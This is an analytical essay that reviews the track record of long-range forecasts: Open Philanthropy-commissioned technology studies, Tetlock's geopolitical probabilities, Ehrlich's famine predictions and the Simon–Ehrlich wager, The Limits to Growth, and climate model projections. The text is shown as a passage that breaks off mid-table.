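The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the largest of these studies from Mullins. It chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, 16 of which contained forecasts of their own. Those 16 contained 769 forecasts, and 761 were specific enough to assess. Researchers looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened, usually in at least two sources, and found it for 435.

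The remaining 43% of the forecasts went unchecked for lack of time or information. The hit rate for the whole set would be 20% if all of those were wrong and 63% if all were right. Neither extreme is likely, but the published results depend on the unchecked forecasts being similar to the checked ones.

Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded when judged by the forecaster's own range of dates or, where there was none, by the 30% margin on either side of the date.

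| Method | Documents | Correct | Checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several methods combined | 1 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Extending trends in data | 3 | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without data | 1 | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 5 | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 5 | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 2 | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| Analysing other sources | 1 | 1 | 8 | 13% |

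Several of the paper's percentages don't match its counts. The UN climate panel's first report has 4 successes out of 15, which is 27%, but the paper gives 6.7%. A 1964 RAND report by Gordon and Helmer has 11 out of 61, which is 18%, but the paper gives 16.4%. The printed percentages correspond to 1 and 10 successes, apparently because somebody left out the successes from each document's second method. The totals by method add up only if the larger counts are right.

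Mullins concluded that extending trends, with or without data, works better than asking experts. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the Gordon and Helmer report, so the comparison is largely between one document from 1964 and a few from later years. Success rates also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Of those that extended trends in data, NASA's *Outlook for Space* had 19 successes out of 28 (68%), while the UN food agency's document had 2 out of 10. The choice of method may well matter, but these figures can't separate its effect from those of the subject, the year or the forecasters' skill.

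The counts by field have a smaller flaw, since they add up to 147 successes rather than 152.

| Field | Correct | Checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |

Economic forecasts had the lowest hit rate, and it would still be the lowest, at 24%, if all five missing successes were economic. But just over half of these forecasts came from games and scenarios, a method that was right only 30% of the time overall. The low rate may be due to economies being hard to predict or to economists using a weak method.

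### Did they beat a guess?

Mullins reported that all seven methods "provide more accurate predictions than uninformed guesses". Uninformed guessing is represented by an imaginary forecaster who is right 21% of the time under the 30% rule. But the statistical test could only show that a method was worse than this forecaster, so passing it doesn't show that a method was better.

Forecasts made by asking experts had a success rate of 17% on the main test, lower than the guesser's. An appendix that uses slightly different counts puts their rate at 15%, which is worse than guessing by a statistically significant margin. The claim is sounder for trends, models and scenarios, whose scores would be very unlikely if their true success rate were 21%.

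The guesser's chances also rise with the horizon. The last column below gives the paper's own figures.

| Horizon | Correct | Checked | Hit rate | Uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 | 128 | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 | 260 | 36% | 23% to 38% |

Mullins found no significant difference in hit rate between forecasts made ten and thirty years ahead, but only because the scoring rule allowed longer forecasts more room for error. The ten-year forecasts beat the guesser by almost three to one, while those for more than twenty years ahead beat it narrowly, if at all.

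### Forecasts that came true too early

Under the 30% rule, a forecast also fails if it comes true too early. The team excluded twelve forecasts from its statistical tests because their dates were wrong by more than 23 years, and nine of those events happened earlier than forecast. In five cases, the event came before the forecast was made. For instance, a 1967 forecast about population in 2000 failed because the researchers judged that it had come true in 1965.

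Muehlhauser explains in his review for Open Philanthropy that the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. This suits a forecast about a new machine but not one about how many people will live somewhere in 2000, since the population can pass the predicted level decades earlier and still be near it in 2000.

A similar problem affects the finding that forecasters are as likely to expect events too early as too late. The researchers could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened (about 57% of the sample), so they had to leave out most of the forecasts of events that hadn't. Anyone who predicted a device that still doesn't exist was too optimistic, so including those forecasts would tilt the balance towards optimism. For events that did happen, the experts were too pessimistic, predicting dates about six years too late on average.

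Finally, the team tried to build a formula that would predict a forecast's accuracy from features such as its method, field and horizon. No combination of up to four features explained at least 80% of the variation in accuracy, which was the team's standard for success. A feature could fall far short of this demanding standard and still be useful.

Muehlhauser doesn't think anyone should draw major conclusions from the study, though he considers its collection of forecasts useful for others to score. His caution seems right for the comparisons between methods. The overall result still shows that even careful official documents were wrong about twice as often as they were right, despite a generous margin on the date.

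### Why Kahn and Wiener have two scores

This collection also includes 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, of which 12 (37.5%) succeeded, compared with 45% in Albright's study. The rates differ partly because Albright judged only the book's list of 100 innovations, while Mullins took forecasts from the whole book, including some about population and the labour force.

The scoring rules also differ. Albright's judges gave their opinion of whether an innovation had arrived. Mullins's researchers looked for the date it arrived, which for a forecast with a 33-year horizon had to fall between about 1990 and 2010. Three of Kahn and Wiener's 20 failures came true decades early and were excluded from the tests for that reason. Counting those three as successes would raise Kahn and Wiener's score to 15 out of 32, or 47%.

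The gap of 7.5 percentage points is also too small to mean much in a sample of 32, because changing two or three verdicts would close it. Neither score is strong evidence about Kahn and Wiener's skill. By Mullins's calculation, an uninformed guess at a 33-year horizon would succeed 35% of the time, almost exactly as often as they did.

### From 14% to 76%

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same research group, tested nine features of about 300 technology forecasts. Only the forecasting method and the horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Hit rates were 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

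The later study found a much higher hit rate for long horizons, although it used the same 30% margin. The more likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy had selected the later study's documents partly for rigour. The earlier study also left out horizons above twenty years, where the margin is widest. That may explain part of the difference, but the later study's hit rate was still 33% at 11 to 20 years. If the selection of documents is the main reason, the 35% hit rate describes unusually careful forecasts, and the rate for ordinary forecasts could be much lower.

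Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The later data contradict the claim about experts, since only 36% of expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 68% of those based on trends in data. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's report, so the disagreement may reflect that report rather than experts in general.

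The highest score, an average of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, went to 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018) collected them for *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* from five 1990s sources, including a *US News & World Report* article, a book by a think-tank scholar and a thriller by Ralph Peters, who was a US Army intelligence officer when he wrote it. Between four and ten senior Army scientists marked each forecast, giving partial credit where the technology had arrived in a different form.

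This scoring rule is lenient. A technology counted as available if any country had a tested prototype, if it was on sale anywhere or if an army was using it experimentally. By that standard, flying cars were available in 1949. Kott and Perconti had a good reason for the choice, because armies often don't buy new weapons until they need them, but it means their score measures what engineers could build. They also removed vague statements and turned claims that something was "possible" into claims that it would happen. Some forecasts contradicted each other. One source expected laser weapons on aircraft and another ruled them out, so one of the two had to be right.

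Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, comes closer to popular forecasts in *Megamistakes* (1989), which reviews predictions of new growth markets in the American business press. He blames many of the failed predictions on writers who were dazzled by a technology and gave too little thought to what customers would pay for. His test is harder to pass than Kott and Perconti's, because a market needs buyers as well as a working product.

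| Study | Forecasts | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American, made 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, over 10 years ahead | Date within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on six subjects, 10 years or more ahead | Date within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
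| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare in 2020 | Prototype, sale or trial use, with partial credit | 76% |

Changing only the scoring rule can close much of the gap between the last two rows. If Mullins had ignored dates and asked only whether each event had ever happened, the score would have risen from 35% to 57%.

### Are information technologies easier to predict?

*Tomorrow's World* and the old magazine articles suggested that people forecast communications better than other technologies. The larger studies found a similar pattern. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts scored an average of 0.87 for technologies that collect, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons for targets in direct view scored 0.50. Fye and colleagues found that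 forecasts about computers and robots did better than those about other technologies, but could not determine why from their data.

Three studies, including Albright's with its 80%, found the same result, but they are less independent than they look because all three cover decades in which computer chips kept getting cheaper and faster. A forecaster who assumed this would continue got dozens of forecasts right for that one reason. The studies support Albright's advice to look for long-running improvements in cost and capability, but they don't show that information technology would stay easy to predict if those improvements slowed.

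None of these researchers counted the developments that forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army that fails to foresee an important weapon may face it in battle.

### Probabilities for the next 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the Good Judgment Project, collected long-range probability forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions break away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

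The main measure was the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Because most countries don't acquire nuclear weapons, even forecasts made with little thought score well. Tetlock and colleagues therefore used both "nothing changes" and the actual frequency of change in each period as baselines. The second has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 could know that frequency. The table gives average scores over all three horizons. Its last row shows roughly what a person would score by giving every case the correct average probability.

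| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Correct average rate every time | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The nuclear experts clearly beat the other forecasters and the baselines, mainly because they were better at distinguishing countries likely to become nuclear powers from unlikely ones. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

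The nuclear experts did not raise more false alarms either. When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, although both groups still beat the baseline. Border forecasts were less accurate and got worse faster as the horizon grew. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while the causes of a secession do not.

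These results conflict with what Tetlock wrote in a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. The new evidence against this is real but weak. It comes from only 15 nuclear experts and from three countries that changed status, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they describe their questions as easy ones from a "placid period of history".

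A single rare event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, against 18% for the other forecasters. The experts scored better because no such use occurred, and they would have scored worse if it had. This one outcome can't show which estimate was closer to the true risk.

### Why these studies teach so little

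In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to find out how reliable long-range forecasts are, and concluded that it is hard to learn much from past ones. He gives seven reasons, and the table shows how they apply to the three most recent of these studies.

| Obstacle | Mullins | Kott and Perconti | Tetlock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Large problem | Large problem | Mostly solved |
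| Facts hard to find | 43% unchecked | Few cases | Mostly solved |
| No stated confidence | Not solved | Not solved | Solved, in steps of 10 points |
| No baseline | Random guess only | Not solved | Solved |
| Weak incentives | Unclear | Unclear | Partly solved |
| Unclear causes | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Doubtful relevance | Mostly official reports | Military technology | Two political subjects |

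Some of these obstacles get worse with time. Mullins's researchers had to score forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, and others about gross national product, a measure that has since gone out of use. Even a specific forecast, made in 1980, that 400 cities would have a million people by 2000 was hard to check because the available sources had no figures for that exact year.

Long-range forecasters have little incentive to be accurate, because few people expect anyone to check a thirty-year forecast. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the forecasters nor their funders had ever scored the best-known long-range forecasts. Tetlock's forecasters knew that somebody would score theirs, but they were anonymous and had little time. Popular forecasters may have the wrong incentives, since a striking prediction attracts an audience long before anyone can test it.

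Newer work based on commercial data avoids several of these problems. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million records of electronic components to follow 204 measurable capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. M'Hamdi and Jeong defined an advance as an improvement of more than about 26% in the level reached by the best 1% of products. They fitted forecasting models to earlier data and tested them on later data.

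The baseline model used only the past record of the best products. Adding twenty indicators of things like competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale did not improve its forecasts. M'Hamdi and Jeong's study combines precise wording, checkable facts and a proper baseline, which none of the older technology studies did. But its forecasts come from statistical models and concern the specifications of components, not whether people will want what engineers make from them.

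The hardest problem is finding out what makes some forecasts better than others. Researchers did not assign methods to forecasters at random in any of these studies, so a successful method may only have attracted better forecasters or easier questions. Muehlhauser's ideal is a series of experiments that test different methods on many long-range questions. Each experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result.

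## Forecasts of famine, resource shortage and climate change

Governments and scientists publish death rates, metal prices and global temperatures every year, so some of the best-known forecasts of catastrophe are easier to check than most forecasts of technology.

### The Population Bomb and Famine 1975!

In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known to colleagues for his work on butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*, a paperback he wrote with his wife Anne. He predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine) and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that the book sold more than two million copies and that Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times. According to Retro Report, he later forecast that 65 million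 of the dead would be Americans.

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, had already published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They expected food crises in several poor countries by 1975, and argued that American farmers could not grow enough wheat for everyone even if they planted all their land. They wanted the United States to sort hungry countries as army doctors sort casualties. It would send food to Pakistan and Tunisia, but not to India, Egypt and Haiti, which they considered beyond saving, or to Libya and the Gambia, which they thought would survive without help. Ehrlich praised the book warmly. The new edition, Paddock and Paddock's *Time of famines* (1976), had no year in its title.

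The UN keeps no official count of deaths from hunger, but Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation can be checked against the overall death rate. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million deaths, or 20 million a year for ten years. In a world of about four billion people, that would have added five deaths per thousand people each year. An encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb* reports an actual death rate of 13 per thousand in 1965–74 and 10 per thousand in 1985–90, and a 24% rise in food consumption per person. Ehrlich's forecast of a rising death rate was therefore wrong, and his forecast of mass starvation could be right only if the death rate from all other causes had suddenly fallen by about half.

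Historians' estimates of deaths from famine in the 1970s, including the famines in Bangladesh and Cambodia, add up to a few million, only a few percent of what Ehrlich predicted. Time reported an estimate of 100,000 deaths in Ethiopia, though nobody had reliable population records. Later editions of Ehrlich's book moved the famines to the 1980s, according to the Cambridge Blog (2017), and that forecast failed too. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. But that figure covers forty years rather than ten, and many people were already dying of hunger before 1968, so it doesn't support a forecast that things would get much worse.

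### Why the great famines did not come

The fear was reasonable at the time. The Nation's *Where Hunger Goes* notes that at several points between the mid-1950s and about 1970, India seemed at risk of a famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943. The United States sent enormous amounts of food. Plant breeders supported by the Rockefeller Foundation developed wheat and rice with short, stiff stems that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, which let farmers use much more fertiliser. India's wheat harvest more than doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s.

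PaperBackSwap, a book-trading site, quotes Ehrlich as writing that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980". India added about 160 million people and had no famine on the scale he expected. Ehrlich has admitted that he underestimated the new crops, but argues that famines were also rarer because birth rates fell, as he had urged in his book. If he is right, his warning helped prevent some of the famines he predicted.

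The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. World population grew by more than 700 million in the 1970s, so farmers had far more people to feed by the end of the decade. The book can't have prompted the new crops either, because an American official coined the phrase "Green Revolution" in March 1968, two months before the book came out. Ehrlich had also written that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs", so it is hard to argue that a programme prevented the famine he forecast.

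Falling birth rates probably mattered more in later decades. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that births per mother fell from six in 1972 to about 2.9 some 35 years later. These figures look more like those for developing countries, since the world average in 1972 was already below five. Ehrlich attributes the fall to women's education and jobs, contraception and the cost of large families. It is hard to say how much one book contributed to any of these.

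The policies these writers recommended would have done serious harm. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) criticises a scientific journal for calling Ehrlich a "visionary" after his death without mentioning that he had supported forced sterilisation in India. If the American government had followed the Paddocks' advice, it would have stopped sending food to India just as the country's harvests were beginning to grow.

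### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages tend to correct themselves, because scarcity raises a material's price, which leads people to use less of it, look for new deposits, invent substitutes and recycle. He expected these responses to leave the price lower than before the shortage. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and bet that the materials would be cheaper by then.

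Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from September 1980. Simon first proposed a stake of $10,000 but reduced it to $1,000, according to Human Progress' *Luck or insight*. On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal. If the same quantities were worth more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they were worth less, Ehrlich would pay it. Ehrlich could lose no more than the metals' original value, while Simon's potential loss was unlimited.

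All five metals became cheaper after inflation, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that the payment was the sum of the five changes in value, so a 24% fall in copper, for example, cost Ehrlich $48. It puts the fall in the value of the $1,000 basket at $576, or 58%, whereas Human Progress puts it at 36%.

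The smaller figure is almost certainly right. Even if tin and tungsten had become worthless and copper had fallen by 24%, the loss would have been only $448, and by Our World in Data's own account nickel and chromium fell only slightly. Ehrlich seems to have paid in 1990 dollars, which would explain the difference. The following calculation uses the rise in American consumer prices over the decade, about 58%, and its third line is worked backwards from the cheque.

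| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the metals in 1980 | $1,000 |
| The same sum in 1990 dollars | about $1,580 |
| Value of the metals in 1990 | about $1,004 |
| Ehrlich's payment | $576.07 |

The payment is 36% of $1,580. Together, the metals cost about as many dollars as they had ten years earlier, but a dollar bought much less.

### Other decades and other goods

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, tested the bet from every starting year since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would usually have won. Others have changed the rules and got different results.

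| Who replayed it | What they compared | Periods | Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket price after inflation | 99 of ten years | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket price after inflation | 84 of 25 years | 59.5% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, after inflation | Each decade since 1900 | About half |
| Human Progress | Hours of work needed to buy the basket | 110 of ten years | 45.8% |
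| Human Progress | Hours of work, without war years | 73 of ten years | 30.1% |

Simon was lucky with his dates, since 1980–90 was one of the fifteen worst periods for Ehrlich. But the 99 ten-year periods that Kiel and colleagues examined overlap heavily. The one starting in 1980, for example, shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1981. The data cover only about eleven separate decades, and winning six or seven of eleven could easily happen by luck.

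Kiel and colleagues also calculate that Ehrlich would have gained 12.8% on average. This can be consistent with Our World in Data's finding that the metals cost roughly what they did in 1900, because equal stakes in goods with volatile prices tend to produce a profit even when the goods are not becoming scarcer. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 of the first becomes $400 and $200 of the second becomes $100, so the pair gains 25% even though as many prices halved as doubled. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, similarly conclude that a careful choice of metals should have won the bet for Ehrlich more often than not.

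Human Progress measures prices in working time, and on that basis the basket became 87% cheaper between 1900 and 2019. This is a good measure of what workers can afford but a poor test of scarcity, because wages rose for many reasons unrelated to mining. The exclusion of war years is based on a clause in the contract that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when the bet ended. But counting the War on Terror as a war removes much of the commodity boom of the 2000s, which owed more to Chinese demand than to the war.

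Simon did worse with timber. In 1996 he bet a forestry professor that its price would fall within five years, and paid up after one. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered him fifteen new bets on trends from 1994 to 2004, such as rising temperatures and less farmland per person. Simon refused, and would have lost eleven of them. He compared the offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' times. His objection was reasonable for farmland, because farmers who get more from each field need less of it, but a warmer climate can do direct harm. Ehrlich and Schneider were almost certain to win several of the bets, such as one that carbon dioxide in the air would increase.

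Ehrlich's loss of the original wager is real evidence against his theory, but one more decade could cancel most of it. Suppose his theory gave him an 80% chance of winning in any decade, and a theory that prices have no trend gave him 50%. His loss would then be two and a half times as likely under the second theory, and somebody who had thought the two equally plausible should now give the second about a 71% chance. Prices have stayed flat since 1900 even though the world now mines about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel, which is much stronger evidence for Simon.

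The wager reflects badly on Ehrlich as a forecaster, since he picked the metals and the date himself, but it has little to do with his main forecast, which was about food. Kirchner remarks in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that the bet was really about what any trend in commodity prices would imply, not the prices themselves, and five metals can't settle a question that large.

### The Limits to Growth

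The Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, officials and business people, commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1972. The team used a computer model called World3. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) lists the model's five main parts as population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources.

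Equations connect the parts, and a computer calculates their values in small steps from 1900 to 2100. In the model, industry grows because people invest some of its output in more factories. As miners use up the best deposits, each further ton takes more machinery to extract, so less output is left to invest. Eventually factories wear out faster than people replace them. Farming, which depends on industrial products such as fertiliser, then declines and the death rate rises. Delays make matters worse, because pollution does some of its damage years after its release, when it is too late to prevent.

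The team made each scenario by changing the assumptions and running the model again. With much larger resources, growth lasted longer and pollution ended it instead. With deliberate limits on births and industrial growth, the model settled into what the team called a "stabilized world". The best-known scenario is the standard run, which assumes business as usual. Gaya Herrington, writing for the Club of Rome (2020), says that in this scenario welfare stops rising around 2020 and collapse starts around 2030.

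None of the team's scenarios predicted collapse by 2000, as Turner points out, although people often claim that the team did. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the team warned that food, living standards and population would fall sharply at some time in the 21st century if growth continued without regard for the environment. That forecast is conditional and has a horizon of up to 128 years, so nobody can score it yet.

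### Comparing the scenarios with the data

Turner compared the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000, and later writers describe the standard run as a good fit. Herrington repeated the comparison with data available in 2019 and a newer version of World3, and found that the data were close to all four scenarios she tested. The scenarios with double the resources and with very rapid technical progress fit best, and the stabilized world fit worst. She could not choose between the best two because, for several variables, the scenarios hardly diverge until after 2020.

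This is a serious weakness in the retests. If four scenarios with different futures all match the past fifty years, nobody can use the match to determine which future is coming. Simply extending the trends of 1972 would probably have matched much of the data too.

A population forecast from 1960 shows that a formula can fit past data well and still predict badly. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* in which the population grows ever faster and becomes infinite on November 13, 2026. It calculates the population by dividing 179 billion by the number of years left before that date, with the number of years raised to the power 0.99. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) quotes their conclusion that our descendants would not starve but "be squeezed to death".

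| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

In 1990, thirty years after publication, the world's population was only about 6% higher than the formula had predicted, so a reviewer could have reported that the world was on course for doomsday. The predicted date passed in November 2026 with about 8.3 billion people alive, and many governments now worry about low birth rates.

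Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further than the earlier retests by using a computer to repeatedly adjust the numbers inside World3 to fit data on world development as closely as possible. The adjusted model still predicts collapse in the coming decade, though most of its peaks are higher and a few years later. Nebel and colleagues report that the largest adjustments were to how long industrial equipment lasts, how slowly pollution takes effect and how long it takes to develop urban and industrial land.

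The commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot* points out that the recalibration varied 35 numbers to match only eight series of data, so quite different settings could fit the past almost equally well but produce different forecasts. The recalibration also kept the model's structure. If the collapse comes from the way the equations connect resources, pollution and industry, the model will still produce it after the numbers change, whether or not the real world works that way.

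*Limits to Growth Update* describes the latest check, in which Berndt Warm uses motor vehicle production as a stand-in for industrial output and finds signs of slowing growth. Cars are a doubtful stand-in because people in rich countries may have enough of them, and because car production is a poor guide to the output of electronics or medicines.

Better tests of the standard run are coming soon. According to Resilience, the run implies that industrial output will start to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. World manufacturing was still growing in 2025. The UN expects population to peak in the 2080s, about fifty years later than in the standard run, so population figures for the late 2030s should show which forecast is wrong.

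### Climate projections since 1970

Climate scientists have published projections of global warming for as long, with a much better record. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for every projection published before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. They found fourteen, in eleven papers, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. They compared these seventeen with five records of the temperatures measured between publication and 2017. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main test because it was too recent.

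A projection can fail in two ways. The scientists may misjudge how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or they may get the response right but misjudge how much gas people will emit. Hausfather and colleagues therefore scored each projection twice. The first score simply compares the projected warming with the measured warming. The second compares the warming per unit of *forcing*, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that gases and particles cause. The formula is

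implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A projection counts as consistent if the 95% range for its difference from the measurements includes zero.

Ten of the seventeen projections were consistent with observations on temperature alone. Four projected too much warming and three too little. After the correction for forcing, fourteen were consistent. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 both with and without the correction.

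| Projection | Period tested | Skill, temperature | Skill, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1981 (first scenario) | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hansen, 1988 (scenario A, high) | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
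| Hansen, 1988 (scenario B, middle) | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988 (scenario C, low) | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The NASA scientist James Hansen presented his 1988 projections to Congress, and critics have attacked them ever since. His middle scenario, which he called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by 54%. It also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mainly because he expected too much methane and too much of the gases used in refrigerators and aerosols. Correcting for forcing still leaves the warming per unit of forcing about a fifth too high (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). This remaining error is within the uncertainty of the measurements, but the correction removes only a little over half of the original error.

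Somebody who wanted to know in 1988 how warm 2017 would be needed a forecast with the right emissions too, so the uncorrected result of ten out of seventeen is the relevant one for that purpose. The corrected result, fourteen out of seventeen, is a better test of whether the scientists understood the climate.

In some respects, the numbers overstate how well the projections did. Hansen's three scenarios used one model with deliberately different emissions, so they are not three independent tests. Some early successes were also partly luck. Several modellers in the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their projected warming too fast, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. Manabe's projection therefore scores worse after the correction.

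"No change" is also an easy baseline to beat in a warming world. This matters for projections made from 1990 onwards, because by then extending the recent temperature trend would also have predicted warming. It matters much less for those of the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. The modellers correctly predicted warming, while extending that trend would have predicted further cooling.

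RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, concludes that the models were right "for mostly the right reasons". Gavin Schmidt, a contributor to the blog, worked on the test and directs the NASA institute where Hansen made his projections, so he is not a neutral judge. But he and his colleagues published all their data and code. RealClimate's *Climate model projections compared to observations* is a running comparison, one version of which extends to January 2021. It also covers satellite measurements several kilometres up, where the models have done less well and have generally shown more warming than the satellites. At the surface, 2023 and 2024 were the hottest years on record, so extending the test beyond 2017 would probably make the projections that looked too warm seem more accurate and those that looked too cool seem less so.

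### Why these alarming forecasts did well

Climate projections probably fared better than famine forecasts mainly because the physics was already known. Laboratory measurements had established how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which does not depend on human behavior. Ehrlich and the Paddocks had to predict how plant breeders, farmers and parents would behave. Climate scientists also had to predict some human behavior to estimate emissions, and were not especially good at it. Most of the old projections overestimated the carbon dioxide in the air, in some cases by 40 parts per million.

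Stating a mechanism helped mainly by letting others learn from a forecast's mistakes. Because Hansen had published his assumptions about each gas, others could work out how much of his error came from his emissions assumptions and how much from his model of the climate. Ehrlich's readers could not do the same for his forecast that "hundreds of millions" would starve. But a mechanism is not enough on its own. World3 also has one, but its equations for how pollution shortens lives or how shortages affect investment rest much more on judgement than calculations of how gases absorb heat do.

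It also helped that temperature changes gradually. A temperature projection that is 20% too high is still useful, while a forecast of famine by a given date is either right or wrong. This partly explains why Mullins, who scored forecasts by their dates, counted only 4 successes out of 15 in the same 1990 IPCC report that does well here. Population also changes gradually, though, and von Foerster's formula still produced an absurd result.

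Open revision improved Schneider's projections. His 1971 projection with S. Ichtiaque Rasool was the worst of the seventeen because their model barely responded to carbon dioxide. He examined the disagreement among such estimates in a 1975 paper, and his 1981 projection with Starley Thompson scored four times as high on temperature. When the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not occur, later editions of his book changed the date but kept the same argument.

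The projections correctly predicted how much the world would warm. That doesn't necessarily mean forecasts of how warming will affect harvests, cities or migration will also be right, because those effects depend on how people adapt. Ehrlich misjudged adaptation in his forecasts about food.

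## Alarms about technology that were averted, unfounded or right

*What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), counts the year 2000 computer bug, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as "successful warnings", or forecasts that helped prevent what they predicted, but spends only a line or so on each. Checking such a claim requires a comparison with what happens when nobody acts, and the evidence for that comparison is much better for some alarms than for others.

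| Alarm | Available comparison |
|---|---|
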